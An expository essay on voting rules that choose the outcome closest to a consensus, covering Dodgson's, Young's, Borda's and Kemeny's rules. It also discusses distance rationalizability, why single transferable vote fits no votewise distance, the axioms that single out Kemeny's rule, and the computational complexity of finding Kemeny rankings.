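Charles Dodgson, an Oxford mathematician, wrote his pamphlet on voting in 1876. Caragiannis, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra credit him with defining the rule that bears his name, but others doubt that he meant to propose it. Fishburn noted that Dodgson only cautiously suggested counting swaps, as part of a more complicated procedure. Nicolaus Tideman thinks he used the rule only implicitly, to criticise other rules. Brandt quotes Dodgson's conclusion that if majorities persistently go in a circle, there ought to be "no election". Dodgson was probably the first to count swaps in this way, but it seems wrong to say he advocated electing the option that needs the fewest.

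The mathematician John Kemeny proposed his rule in 1959. Like Dodgson's rule, it is a distance rule by definition. Later work showed that rules people had invented for other reasons can also be described using distances. Farkas and Nitzan described Borda's rule this way in 1979, and Nitzan did the same for plurality in 1981. In 2008 Meskanen and Nurmi published a long list of rules with a consensus and a distance for each, though not all of these distances are votewise.

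One entry on the list, for Young's rule, was wrong. The rule, which H. Peyton Young defined in 1977, elects the option that becomes a Condorcet winner after the fewest voters are removed. (Young's own version also lets the option tie some of its contests.) Meskanen and Nurmi claimed that the rule was the same as using the Condorcet consensus and measuring distance by the number of ballots replaced. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko refute this in *On Distance Rationalizability of Some Voting Rules* with an election of 29 voters. Five put a first, eight have the ranking bcad, eight have cdab and eight have dbac. Option a loses to each of the others by 13–16.

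Replacing a *bcad* ballot with one that ranks *a* first gives *a* one more vote against *b* and one more against *c*, and keeps its vote against *d*. Three replacements, one from each group of eight, are enough to make *a* the Condorcet winer by 15–14 in every contest. Option *b* loses to *d* by 11–18 and needs four replacements, while *c* and *d* need more.

Removing a bcad voter also removes a vote against a in its contests with b and c, but it takes away one of a's votes against d, so a needs 12 removals. Removing the eight cdab voters is enough for b, so Young's rule prefers b to a, whereas the rule that counts replacements elects a. Meskanen and Nurmi had thus described a different rule without realising it. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2018) call it the voter replacement rule "until a better name for it is found" in *Rationalizations of Condorcet-Consistent Rules via Distances of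 Hamming Type*.

They also give a correct distance for Young's rule, which was surprisingly hard to find. Because a distance is symmetric, it can't count the removal of voters without also counting their addition. Adding voters who put an option first helps it at least as much as removing voters who don't, so a simple count would favour additions. Counting additions gives maximin, which elects the option with the most votes in its worst head-to-head contest. If an option gets t of n votes in its worst contest and loses or ties, it needs n − 2t + 1 new supporters to become the Condorcet winner.

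Elkind and colleagues get Young's rule instead by defining a distance between two electorates, one of which contains the other. If they differ by k voters and the larger has M voters, the distance is 2 − 1/(k + M² + 1). Adding voters increases M, so any addition produces a greater distance than the removals one might need. A route that combines additions and removals takes at least two steps, and its total distance is always more than 2. The formula works, but it seems unlikely that anyone would choose it as a measure of disagreement unless they were already trying to arrive at Young's rule.

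## Is this an alternative to voting rules or another description of them?

Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko designed their distance to fit Young's rule, which already existed. With enough freedom in choosing the distance, one can find a distance that fits almost any voting rule. Lerer and Nitzan proved this in 1985, and Campbell and Nitzan generalised the result in 1986. Elkind and colleagues proved it again in 2010, unaware of the older papers until a reviewer mentioned them.

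### Almost every rule fits

The theorem covers rules under which every option is the sole winner in some profile, and consensus classes in which every option is the consensus winner in some profile. Such a rule picks the winner of the nearest consensus, under some distance, if and only if it elects only the consensus winner in every profile of the class.

The rule has to agree with the class because a consensus profile is at distance zero from itself and further from every other profile, so its own winner must win. Profile 1 is a Condorcet consensus on a, but Borda's rule elects b, so no distance can produce Borda's rule from the Condorcet class. A rule that elects the option with the fewest last places doesn't agree even with the strictest class, because it declares a tie between a and b when every ballot is abc.

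Surprisingly, agreement with the consensus class is enough for a rule to be described as choosing the closest consensus. Hadjibeyli and Wilson (2016), in *Distance Rationalization of Social Rules*, give a short proof using a distance that Campbell and Nitzan defined from the rule's own results. Two different profiles are at distance 1 if one has a single winner that also wins, alone or in a tie, in the other. Otherwise they are at distance 2. This satisfies the triangle inequality because a detour through a third profile has length at least 2, and no two profiles are farther apart than that.

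Any profile outside the consensus class is at distance 1 from every consensus on x if the rule elects x at that profile, and at distance 2 if it doesn't. The nearest consensus profiles are therefore always those on the options the rule elects.

This works for absurd rules too. Suppose a rule elects the candidate all voters rank first, if there is one, and otherwise elects a. If 99 voters rank c over b over a, and one ranks b over c over a, then a wins even though everybody ranks it last. By Campbell and Nitzan's distance, a is still the "closest consensus", because this profile is at distance 1 from one in which all 100 voters put a first, but at distance 2 from the one in which the single dissenter has switched to the majority's ranking.

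If we know only that a rule minimises the distance to a consensus, we therefore know little more than that it respects the consensus class. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, in *Good Rationalizations of Voting Rules*, call such results "meaningless" unless one restricts the distance.

They allow only votewise distances and the four consensus classes from the previous section. Under a votewise distance, a voter's change from bca to cba has the same size in every profile, so nobody can adjust it from one profile to the next to get a particular winner. Elkind and colleagues argue that the outcome of an election should depend on the ballots in a simple and transparent way. Baigent proved in 1987 that no rule can treat voters alike, respect unanimity, and also meet the ideal that a small change in opinions never causes a large change in the outcome.

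### Why single transferable vote doesn't fit

Single transferable vote repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places from all the ballots, until one option is left. Elkind and colleagues show that, under two conditions, it has no votewise description with any of the four classes. The distance must be neutral, meaning that renaming the options doesn't change it. The norm must ignore the order of the voters and never fall when a voter's change gets larger.

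The argument is simplest for the "same first choice" class with the sum. Under a neutral distance, the cost of bringing an option to the top of a ballot depends only on its position. With three options, let s be the cost from second place and t the cost from third. Suppose there are two abc voters, two bca voters and a fifth voter who ranks c first:

| Fifth ballot | Single transferable vote elects | Cost of a | Cost of b |
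|---|---|---|---|
| cab | a | s + 2t | 2s + t |
| cba | b | 3t | 3s |

In both cases c is eliminated first and the fifth voter decides between a and b. The cost is lower for a in the top row only if t is smaller than s, and lower for b in the bottom row only if s is smaller than t. No distance can satisfy both conditions, even with another ordinary norm.

In the top row, a and b have two first places each, but b has two second places and a has only one. Judged by positions alone, b is at least as good. Single transferable vote elects a because, once c is eliminated, the fifth voter's preference for a over b decides the result. Adding up a separate penalty for each voter can't reproduce this.

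The "majority's first choice" class fails on the same profile. Both a and b need one more first place for a majority, and each can get it from a ballot that ranks it second or one that ranks it third. They are therefore at equal distances from a consensus, although a is the only winner. For the "same ranking" class, Elkind and colleagues derive a similar contradiction from the same two profiles.

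No distance can reproduce single transferable vote using the Condorcet consensus class, because single transferable vote can eliminate a Condorcet winner. With two abc voters, two cba voters and one bac voter, b beats both rivals 3–2 but has the fewest first places, so it is eliminated first.

Meskanen and Nurmi found a distance for single transferable vote, but it isn't votewise. Elkind and colleagues think a votewise description with a distance that favours some options is unlikely, though they don't rule it out. It would also be an odd way to describe a rule that treats all options alike. Requiring a votewise distance therefore limits which rules "closest consensus" can describe, though this doesn't show that single transferable vote is a bad rule.

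### Scoring rules as prices for positions

With the "same first choice" class, the sum and a neutral distance, the distance from a ballot to the nearest one that puts a given option first depends only on that option's place on the ballot. Call this distance βₖ for an option in kth place, so β₁ is 0. An option's total distance is the sum of these numbers over all ballots. If an option gets βₘ − βₖ points for being kth out of m, the option with the smallest total distance has the highest score, so the rule is a scoring rule. As long as βₖ never gets smaller as k increases, a lower place never earns more points.

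The converse also holds, because the weighted distances of the previous section produce any scoring rule whose points never increase down the ballot. Some of these distances are zero between two different ballots. Elkind and colleagues show that a small positive distance can be used for such pairs instead, unless first and second place earn the same points. If they do, a profile in which everyone ranks a first and b second ends in a tie between a and b, so the rule doesn't agree with the consensus class.

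Most of the detail in the distance therefore doesn't affect the result. With three options, a neutral distance has four free numbers, which are the distances from abc to acb, bac, cba and bca. The distance to cab must equal the distance to bca. But the winner depends only on the ratio of t to s, which is 2 for Borda's rule and 1 for plurality.

In Profile 1 (three abc voters, two bca voters), a costs 2t and b costs 3s, so b wins if t is more than 1.5 times s. For people who accept this class and the sum, plurality and Borda's rule differ here only in whether t is above that threshold. A rule that gives 5, 2 and 0 points has costs of 3 and 5, a ratio of about 1.67, so it elects b by 16 points to 15.

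### Which choice gives which property

A votewise description also makes it easier to tell which properties a rule has, because many follow from the class, the distance or the norm. Elkind and colleagues prove several such results, some of them for p-norms, which take the pth root of the sum of the pth powers of the voters' changes. The sum is the case p = 1, and the maximum is the limit as p grows. The conditions in the table are sufficient, so a rule that doesn't meet them may still have the property.

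| Property | Consensus class | Distance between ballots | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Any of the four | Any | Ignores the order of the voters |
| Neutrality | Any of the four | Neutral | Any |
| Reinforcement | Same first choice | Any | p-norm with finite p |
| Monotonicity | Same first choice or majority's first choice | Neutral, with lower places never cheaper | Never falls when a change grows |

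The norm matters for anonymity because it combines the voters' changes. A norm that counted the chair's change twice would give the chair more influence than the others. Hadjibeyli and Wilson prove a converse, that every anonymous rule with a distance description has one in which both the class and the distance are anonymous. But their proof uses a variant of Campbell and Nitzan's artificial distance, so it doesn't give a votewise distance.

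Reinforcement requires that if two separate electorates have winners in common, those options, and no others, win when the electorates merge. The rule that sums voters' distances satisfies this. All voters in the merged electorate rank x first exactly when all voters in both parts do, so the merged electorate's distance from consensus on x is the sum of the two parts' distances. An option with the smallest distance in both parts therefore has the smallest total, and an option beaten in either part has a larger one. For other finite values of p, the same argument works with pth powers of the distances.

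Reinforcement fails for the maximum. Suppose three voters have the ballots acb, bca and abc, and we use the swap distance. Each option is last on one ballot and needs 2 swaps to reach the top of it, so all three tie. A fourth voter with the ballot abc would, alone, elect a. Under reinforcement, a should then win outright when this voter joins the other three, but the largest change for each option is still 2, so the tie remains. This contradicts Hadjibeyli and Wilson's statement that reinforcement also holds for the maximum. The maximum guarantees only that options winning in both groups still win when the groups combine, possibly along with others.

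The argument also fails for the majority class, since a majority of the whole electorate need not be a majority in each part. Elkind and colleagues give an example for majority Borda, which takes the sum of the swaps over the cheapest bare majority of ballots:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | badec |
| 1 | abdec |
| 2 | cbaed |
| 1 | cdaeb |
| 1 | dabec |

A majority is four voters. Option b is first on one ballot and second on three, so it needs 3 swaps to be first on four ballots. Option c is first on three ballots but last on the others, so it needs 4 swaps to gain a fourth first place. The other options need at least 4, so b wins. If we duplicate every ballot, a majority is seven. Now b needs 5 swaps, but c has six first places and needs only 4, so c wins. Majority Borda, like Dodgson's rule, can therefore change its winner when every ballot is copied, and here two identical electorates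 that each elect b would elect c if they merged.

Monotonicity means that extra support never turns a winner into a loser. It follows almost directly from the condition on the distance when consensus means "same first choice" or "majority's first choice". If a voter moves the winner up, the distance to the nearest consensus on the winner can only fall or stay the same, and the distances for the options it passes can only rise or stay the same.

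With the "same ranking" class, a voter's distance to a whole ranking matters, and the proof needs a stronger condition. When a voter moves c up, the ballot must get at least as much closer to every ranking with c on top as it does to any ranking with another option on top. The swap distance meets this condition. If c moves up by k places, the ballot gets exactly k swaps closer to every ranking with c on top and, by the triangle inequality, at most k swaps closer to any other ranking.

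Spearman's distance, which adds up how many places each option moves, fails the condition. The ballot debcfg is at distance 8 from both cbdefg, where c is first, and dcefgb, where d is first. If the voter moves c up past b, the distance to cbdefg stays at 8 but the distance to dcefgb drops to 6, so supporting c brings the ballot closer to a ranking that d wins. The proof therefore doesn't cover Litvak's rule, which combines Spearman's distance with the "same ranking" class, though this doesn't prove that extra support can hurt a winner under that rule. With the Condorcet class, extra support can hurt a winner even under the swap distance, as Fishburn's example against Dodgson's rule showed.

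### A map of the profiles

Many rules depend only on what share of the voters holds each ranking. For these rules, *Distance Rationalization of Anonymous and Homogeneous Voting Rules* (Hadjibeyli and Wilson, 2016) treats each profile as a point whose coordinates are the shares. Three options have six possible rankings, and the six shares add up to 1, so the points fill a five-dimensional simplex, a shape with six corners. At each corner, all voters have the same ranking. The edge between the abc and acb corners consists of the profiles in which everyone ranks a first. Profile 1 is two fifths of the way from the abc corner to the bca corner.

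If the norm is the sum, the distance between two points is the earth mover's distance, which is the least distance, averaged over all voters, that voters must move between rankings to turn one point into the other. Suppose two voters have the ballot abc and three have bac, and the target profile has two bac voters and three cba voters. With the discrete distance, three of the five voters have to change, so the distance is 3/5. With the swap distance, the changes take at least eight swaps, so the distance is 8/5.

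Each option wins in the region of points closer to its consensus profiles than to any other option's. Ties occur on the borders between regions, so the shape of the borders determines how often a rule fails to pick a single winner. For the "same ranking" and "same first choice" classes with any finite p-norm, Hadjibeyli and Wilson show that the borders lie in a finite number of hyperplanes, the equivalent of straight lines in a flat drawing. The share of profiles that produce ties therefore shrinks toward zero as the electorate grows.

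The maximum can be much worse. With the swap distance and the "same ranking" class, all options tie once every possible ranking has at least one supporter, because every ranking is then the reverse of somebody's ballot. For example, a million abc voters and one voter for each of the other five rankings would produce a three-way tie.

Even the sum can produce ties across large regions when the consensus class is unusual. In a city where people can only walk along a grid of streets, one café might be two blocks east and two blocks north of another. Everyone who lives north-west of both is then equally far from each, so the places at equal distance fill an area instead of a line. Hadjibeyli and Wilson construct consensus classes for which large regions of the simplex tie in this way, but these classes favour some options over others, and the two know of no natural example.

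Their objection to the Condorcet class seems more serious. Suppose six million voters are divided equally among the six rankings of three options, and one more voter submits the ballot abc. Then a is the Condorcet winner, by one vote in each contest, and the class treats this near-tie as a consensus on a. If the extra ballot were bac, the class would treat the profile as a consensus on b. Hadjibeyli and Wilson think that the consensus profiles for different options should be clearly separated, which rules out both the Condorcet class and "majority's first choice", where one vote can make the same difference. A follower of Condorcet could reply that a one-vote majority is still a majority, but that supports choosing a, not calling the profile a consensus. Whether rules based on the Condorcet class often produce ties is an open question.

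### Reading old rules and making new ones

Minimising the distance to a consensus is mainly another way to describe voting rules. With a votewise distance, this description splits the case for a rule into assumptions that people can dispute separately. But the same rule can have several such descriptions, so its supporters may not hold the assumptions in any particular one.

Elkind and colleagues show that plurality, for example, also has a votewise description with the "same ranking" class. For three options, two different ballots are at distance 1 if they have the same first choice or if one is a rotation of the other, as with abc and bca, and at distance 2 otherwise. This makes abc closer to bca than to bac, although bac is only one swap away. A person can support plurality without believing this. Borda's rule has no description that combines the "same ranking" class with a neutral distance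 and the sum. Anyone who defends it as the closest consensus under a neutral distance and the sum therefore has to accept that voters can reach a consensus without agreeing on the whole ranking.

The framework also lets researchers create new rules, such as Majority Borda, by changing one part of a description and keeping the rest. In *Homogeneity and Monotonicity of Distance-Rationalizable Voting Rules*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko compare such rules to grading students on their best five assignments out of six. They expect these rules to be harder to manipulate than ordinary scoring rules, because a voter who already ranks an option lower than most other voters do can't hurt it further by moving it to the bottom.

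Dodgson's rule with the maximum in place of the sum is another example. Elkind and colleagues also show how far a rule changed in this way can depart from the original. With n voters, the total change is between one and n times the largest single change, so an option that wins under the maximum never needs more than n times the total change of the option that wins under the sum. This guarantee is loose for a committee of five and almost useless for a national electorate.

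## Which ranking is closest to everyone's?

Borda's and Dodgson's rules measure how far the voters are from agreeing on a winner. Kemeny's rule measures how far they are from agreeing on a whole ranking. If the ballots are v₁, …, vₙ and d is the swap distance, a possible group ranking r has the total

K(r) = d(r, v₁) + d(r, v₂) + … + d(r, vₙ),

and the rule outputs the ranking with the lowest total, or several rankings if they tie. Since the swap distance counts pairs, the head-to-head results are enough to calculate the total. For every pair with x above y in r, add the number of voters who prefer y to x.

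In Profile 2 (four abc voters, three bca voters, two cab voters), a beats b by 6–3, b beats c by 7–2, and c beats a by 5–4. The table shows how many voters each ranking goes against on each pair:

| Ranking | On a and b | On b and c | On a and c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| bca | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| bac | 6 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| cab | 3 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| acb | 3 | 7 | 5 | 15 |
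| cba | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |

A ranking that followed all three majorities would have a total of 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, but the majorities form a cycle, so no such ranking exists. Each majority that a ranking reverses adds its margin to the 9. Reversing c's majority over a adds 1, a's over b adds 3, and b's over c adds 5. The ranking abc reverses only c's majority over a, so it has the smallest total, 10. With three options, Kemeny's rule always breaks a cycle at its weakest majority. With more options, cycles can overlap, and the rule reverses the set of majorities with the smallest total margin that breaks them all.

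### Why a Condorcet winner comes first

Swapping two adjacent options in a group ranking changes only the comparison between those two. If a majority prefers the lower one, the swap reduces the total distance to the voters' rankings, so the original ranking wasn't the closest. A Condorcet winner, which beats every other option by majority, must therefore come first in every Kemeny ranking, because anywhere else it would be directly below an option it beats. For the same reason, an option that loses to all the others must come last, and if every option in one group beats every option outside it, the whole group must rank above the rest.

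Young and Levenglick (1977) say in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* that Kemeny didn't mention this property. He also left open whether to minimise the sum of the distances or the sum of their squares. In Profile 1 (three abc voters, two bca voters), squaring gives bac a total of 5 and abc 8, so b would come first even though a is the Condorcet winner. Young and Levenglick take this as a strong reason to use the plain sum.

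### Why count swaps?

Kemeny didn't simply pick the swap distance. He listed conditions that a distance between rankings ought to meet, and showed that only the swap distance meets them. He published the conditions in 1959 and the proof in a 1962 book with Laurie Snell. Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri (2012), in *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation*, restate the conditions for rankings without ties:

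- It is a distance in the usual sense.
- Renaming the options doesn't change it.
- Going from r to t through s adds nothing to the distance if s lies between r and t, and adds something otherwise. Here "between" means that s agrees with r or with t on every pair.
- The smallest distance between two different rankings is 1.

Kemeny had a fifth condition. If two rankings differ only in how they order a block of consecutive options, the distance must not depend on whether the block is near the top or near the bottom. Farnoud and colleagues show that this already follows from the other four. With three options, there are two direct routes from abc to its reverse:

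- abc, bac, bca, cba, which swaps the top pair, then the bottom pair, then the top pair
- abc, acb, cab, cba, which swaps the bottom pair, then the top pair, then the bottom pair

Every stop on both routes lies between abc and cba, so both routes have the same length. Two top swaps and one bottom swap therefore cover the same distance as one top swap and two bottom swaps, so a top swap covers the same distance as a bottom swap. The same argument works for any three neighbouring places in a longer ranking. Farnoud and colleagues conjectured that the fifth condition is also unnecessary when voters may rank options as tied, and Can and Storcken proved this in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance* (2018).

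The condition about "between" is the most restrictive. The discrete distance fails it because the ranking bac lies between abc and bca, but each of the three is at distance 1 from the others, so going through bac doubles the distance. Spearman's distance also fails, because abc is at distance 4 from cba, while the three steps of either route above add up to 6.

Replacing the swap distance with another can change who wins. In an example from Nurmi, four voters have the ballot acb, three have bca and two have cab. Option c beats a by 5–4 and b by 6–3, so Kemeny's rule ranks c first. With Spearman's distance, a wins because acb has the smallest total distance from the ballots, 16, compared with 20 for cab.

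### Should the top of a ranking count for more?

Farnoud and colleagues think the swap distance is wrong for many purposes. They use the example of a list of the world's best cities to live in, which begins with Melbourne, Vienna, Vancouver, Toronto and Calgary. Swapping Toronto and Calgary counts as one swap, the same as swapping Melbourne and Vienna, but readers are much more likely to notice the second change. They also cite search engine data showing that the gap in clicks between the first and second results is far larger than the gaps further down. A page that half the rankings put at the top and half at the bottom will get more visitors than one that is always in the middle.

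To fix this, they weaken the condition about "between". For two rankings that disagree on more than one pair, they require only that going through at least one ranking between them, rather than every one, adds nothing to the distance. They also allow a distance of zero between different rankings. The distances that meet these weaker conditions are exactly those that give a weight to a swap at each position and add up the weights of the swaps that turn one ranking into the other, choosing the swaps with the smallest total. In their example, swapping the top two cities has a weight of 1 and each swap further down has 0.9 times the weight of the one above it, so swapping Toronto and Calgary has a weight of about 0.73. (The paper gives 0.66, which is the weight one place lower.) They also propose distances in which swapping similar options counts for less. Toronto and Calgary are both in Canada,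 whereas Melbourne and Vienna are on different continents.

Such weights have a drawback that doesn't appear in the search-engine examples. Suppose four voters have the ballot abc, two have bac and three have cba. Option b is the Condorcet winner, beating a by 5–4 and c by 6–3, and Kemeny's rule outputs bac with a total distance of 10, ahead of abc with 11. If a swap of the lower two places counts half as much as a swap of the top two, abc has a total of 8 and bac has 8.5, so a wins. The three cba voters prefer b to a, but they express this at the bottom of their ballots, where it now counts for half. If swaps below the top count for nothing, only first places matter, and the rule elects the plurality winner.

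*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019) studies a distance that gives more weight to differences near the top of a ranking without requiring anyone to choose the weights. The distance between two rankings is the number of sets of up to k options in which their top options differ. With three options and k = 3, swapping the top two options of abc changes the top option in {a, b} and {a, b, c}, while swapping the bottom two changes it only in {b, c}. A top swap therefore adds exactly twice as much distance as a bottom swap, as in the example above, and the rule can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first.

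This drawback may be acceptable for a list of search results, but it is harder to justify in an election. The fact that readers of a ranking notice changes at the top doesn't show that the cba voters care less than the others about the choice between a and b.

### What singles out Kemeny's rule

Young and Levenglick proved that, among neutral rules that output rankings, Kemeny's is the only one that satisfies reinforcement and a Condorcet condition. Reinforcement here means that if two separate electorates have group rankings in common, the merged electorate's group rankings are exactly those shared ones. Under the Condorcet condition, no group ranking may put y directly above x if a majority prefers x to y. If x and y tie head to head, swapping them where they are adjacent in a group ranking must give another group ranking.

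Kemeny's rule meets the Condorcet condition because swapping two neighbouring alternatives in a ranking changes only one pairwise comparison. Like Borda's rule, it satisfies reinforcement because merging two electorates adds their totals.

The surprising part is that no other neutral rule does both. Profile 2 shows how the conditions force the result without any mention of distance. Split the nine voters into two groups:

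| Ballot | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 2 | 2 |
| bca | 2 | 1 |
| cab | 2 | 0 |

In group 1, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 4–2. The Condorcet condition excludes acb, bac and cba, since each puts an option directly above one that beats it. Nothing in the ballots favours any of the other three rankings, so abc, bca and cab tie. In group 2, a beats b and c by 2–1 and b beats c by 3–0, and only abc passes the Condorcet condition. Since abc is the only ranking that wins in both groups, by reinforcement it must be the group ranking of all nine voters.

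The general proof starts by showing that the result depends only on the majority margins. Suppose electorates A and B have the same margins and C has the opposite ones. In A and C together, every pair of options ties, so the Condorcet condition makes all rankings tie. By reinforcement, adding A and C to B therefore leaves B's result unchanged. For the same reason, adding B and C to A leaves A's result unchanged. Both additions produce the same merged electorate, so A and B must have the same result. The rest of the proof uses convex geometry to show that this result must be Kemeny's ranking.

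Summing a neutral weighted swap distance over the voters also gives a rule that satisfies reinforcement. The theorem therefore implies that if this rule's results ever differ from Kemeny's, it must violate the Condorcet condition for some set of votes.

*Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) restates another set of conditions, which Young found in 1988. This set replaces the Condorcet condition with unanimity and the requirement that deleting the top or bottom option of the group ranking leave the order of the others unchanged. Kemeny's rule meets this requirement because, if the remaining options had a closer order, putting the deleted option back at the top or bottom of it would give a closer full ranking than the one the rule chose.

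### Winners can still change when electorates merge

Reinforcement holds for Kemeny's rankings but not for the winners at the top of them. Suppose a city has two districts:

| Ballot | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 4 | 0 |
| bca | 3 | 0 |
| cab | 3 | 2 |
| acb | 0 | 3 |

In the north, a beats b by 7–3, b beats c by 7–3 and c beats a by 6–4. Kemeny's rule reverses the weakest majority and outputs abc. In the south, a beats c by 3–2 and everybody ranks b last, so the output is acb. Option a wins in both districts, but across the whole city c beats both a and b by 8–7, so c wins. Reinforcement for rankings doesn't apply here because the districts have different rankings.

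Every Condorcet rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike has this flaw. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) shows that five voters are enough to make such a rule violate reinforcement for winners. Suppose three voters have the ballots abc, bca and cab. All three options must tie. Two more voters have the ballots abc and bac. If a and b tie among these two voters, as they do under Kemeny's rule, reinforcement requires a and b to tie among all five. But a beats both b and c by 3–2 in the merged electorate, so it must win alone. Young had already proved in 1975 that if a rule for choosing winners treats all voters alike and all options alike and satisfies reinforcement, it is essentially a scoring rule, possibly with further scoring rules to break ties.

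The value of reinforcement for rankings therefore depends on what the group needs. A committee that wants to rank ten projects by priority can be reassured that if its two halves produce the same list, the full committee will too. If it wants one winner, its members will probably care more about the two districts that both elected *a*. With ten options, the condition will also seldom apply, because two electorates will rarely agree on the complete order.

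### How far can Borda and Dodgson be from Kemeny?

Borda's rule can't completely reverse Kemeny's ranking. *A geometric examination of Kemeny's rule* (Saari and Merlin, 2000) shows that Borda's rule always ranks Kemeny's top option above Kemeny's bottom option, and that Kemeny's rule always ranks Borda's top option above Borda's bottom one.

Kemeny's winner always has at least an average Borda score. Moving it from the top of the Kemeny ranking to the bottom would reverse all of its comparisons and no others. Since this can't lower the total distance, the winner must get at least half of all the votes in its head-to-head contests, and those votes add up to its Borda score. By the same argument, the bottom option's score is at most average. In Profile 2, the average Borda score is 9, and a has 10 while c has 7.

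This still allows much disagreement, since with ten options, several can have above-average scores. But other scoring rules don't guarantee even this. If two voters rank the options abc, two rank them cba and one ranks them bac, Kemeny's rule outputs bac. Under plurality, a and c have two first places each and b has one, so c, which Kemeny's rule ranks last, finishes above b, which it ranks first.

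Dodgson's rule can give a very different result from Kemeny's, even though both use the swap distance and both elect a Condorcet winner if there is one. *A comparison of Dodgson's method and Kemeny's rule* (Ratliff, 2001) uses geometry to explain how the two can conflict. With four or more options, the Dodgson winner can be anywhere in Kemeny's ranking. Ratliff explains elsewhere that Kemeny's rule has to resolve every cycle, while Dodgson's rule only has to pick a winner and can leave a cycle among the other options.

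In Brandt's example with 29 voters, Dodgson's rule elects D, but Kemeny's rule must rank D last because D loses to every other option. Klamler (2004), in *The Dodgson ranking and its relation to Kemeny’s method and Slater’s rule*, extends Dodgson's rule to produce rankings and shows that Kemeny's winner can be anywhere in them, even last.

Kemeny's rule avoids most of the defects that Brandt found in Dodgson's. Copying every ballot multiplies all the totals by the same number, so it can't change the result. Moving a winner up on a ballot can't make it lose, and an option that loses to all the others can't win. But near-copies are still a problem. With five ABC voters, four BCA voters and three CAB voters, Kemeny's rule elects A by reversing C's 7–5 majority over A. If we add an option that every voter ranks just below C, it also beats A by 7–5. Keeping A on top now means reversing two majorities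 with a total margin of 4. Putting B on top means reversing A's 8–4 majority over B, which also has a margin of 4, so A and B tie. Adding a second near-copy of C makes B the winner.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often majorities form cycles. The judges' rankings in 30 Olympic figure-skating competitions contained as many as 19 cycles, some involving as many as nine skaters. Borda's rule, Kemeny's rule and the two rules the sport had used could produce noticeably different rankings. Figure skating is probably an unusually hard case, because a small panel ranks a long list of skaters, many of them similar in quality. The data show that cycles occur in real competitions, but are a poor guide to how often the rules would disagree in an election with millions of voters and four candidates.

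### Finding the closest ranking

With three options, one can compare all six rankings by hand. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and twenty have about 2.4 quintillion. The main difficulty is the number of options rather than the number of voters, since the rule needs only the head-to-head results.

Probably no method can find a Kemeny ranking quickly in every case. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (2023) cites a 1989 proof by Bartholdi and colleagues that the problem is NP-hard. In 2005 Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved a more exact result, that Kemeny's rule is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, the class of problems a fast algorithm could solve if it could get answers to a limited number of questions from NP.

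Dodgson's rule is also NP-hard, but it is manageable if some option is close to being the Condorcet winner. Fellows, Jansen and colleagues (2008) describe an algorithm by Betzler and colleagues that checks whether k swaps are enough to make an option the Condorcet winner. Its running time roughly doubles with each additional swap, but grows only in proportion to the number of voters.

Kemeny's rule can be hard to compute with as few as three voters. With one voter, the answer is that voter's ballot. With two, either ballot is an answer, because by the triangle inequality no ranking's total distance to the two ballots can be smaller than the distance between them. The problem was already known to be NP-hard with four voters, but the case of three remained open until two preprints in July 2026. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (2026) reports that this case is NP-hard too.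 *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) goes further and shows that deciding whether an option is a Kemeny winner is Θ₂ᵖ-complete even with three voters. Larger odd numbers of voters are at least as hard, because adding a ballot and its exact reverse leaves all the margins unchanged.

Checking a result is hard too. According to *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, deciding whether a given ranking is a closest one is coNP-complete. Some correct results therefore probably have no short proof that could convince a sceptical voter, which is awkward for a public election. But anyone who finds a closer ranking can prove an announced result wrong by comparing the two rankings' total distances from the votes.

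Many real cases are far easier than these results suggest. One can first divide the options into groups so that every option in a higher group beats every option in a lower one, and then rank each group separately. In the skating data, a group of nine skaters would have only 362,880 possible orders to compare. Finding the winner is also easy when preferences are single-peaked, and *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) lists several other restrictions that make it easy.

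When a large group of options remains, one exact method finds the best order of smaller sets first and builds up to the full ranking. In the best order of any set, the options above the last one are also in their best order. A computer can therefore try each option in last place and reuse the order it has already stored for the others. With twenty options, it considers about a million sets instead of 2.4 quintillion orders.

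Another approach is integer programming. For each pair of options, let p(x, y) be 1 if x ranks above y and 0 otherwise. If n(y, x) is the number of voters who prefer y to x, the task is to

minimise Σ n(y, x) · p(x, y)

subject to p(x, y) + p(y, x) = 1 for every pair, and p(x, y) + p(y, z) + p(z, x) ≤ 2 for every three options.

The last condition excludes cycles. A solver typically starts by allowing values between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy. If the solution has only zeros and ones, it is a Kemeny ranking. Otherwise, the solver adds constraints or splits the problem into cases.

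By 2006, programs of this kind could sometimes rank 40 candidates in seconds. But on a PC of the time, they couldn't solve some randomly generated elections with 40 candidates and only five voters in a useful amount of time. Random ballots are especially hard because they contain little agreement. Computers and solvers have improved since then, but *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (2025) still describes the existing exact algorithms as impractical for large instances. The paper extends an earlier theorem that helps settle the order of some pairs of candidates in advance, which leaves fewer rankings to search.

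If finding the closest ranking would take too long, one can settle for a ranking that is provably not much worse. The simplest method is to choose the ballot with the smallest total distance to the others. By the triangle inequality, its total is less than twice the minimum over all rankings.

Spearman's distance gives a similar guarantee. It is never less than the swap distance and never more than twice as large, so the ranking that minimises the total Spearman distance has at most twice the minimum number of swaps. This ranking is easy to find because the distance an option adds to the total depends only on its own place. Farnoud and colleagues use a generalised version of this method for their weighted distances. Other algorithms can get as close to the minimum number of swaps as one likes, say within 1%. Their running time grows only polynomially with the number of options, but it rises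 steeply with the accuracy required.

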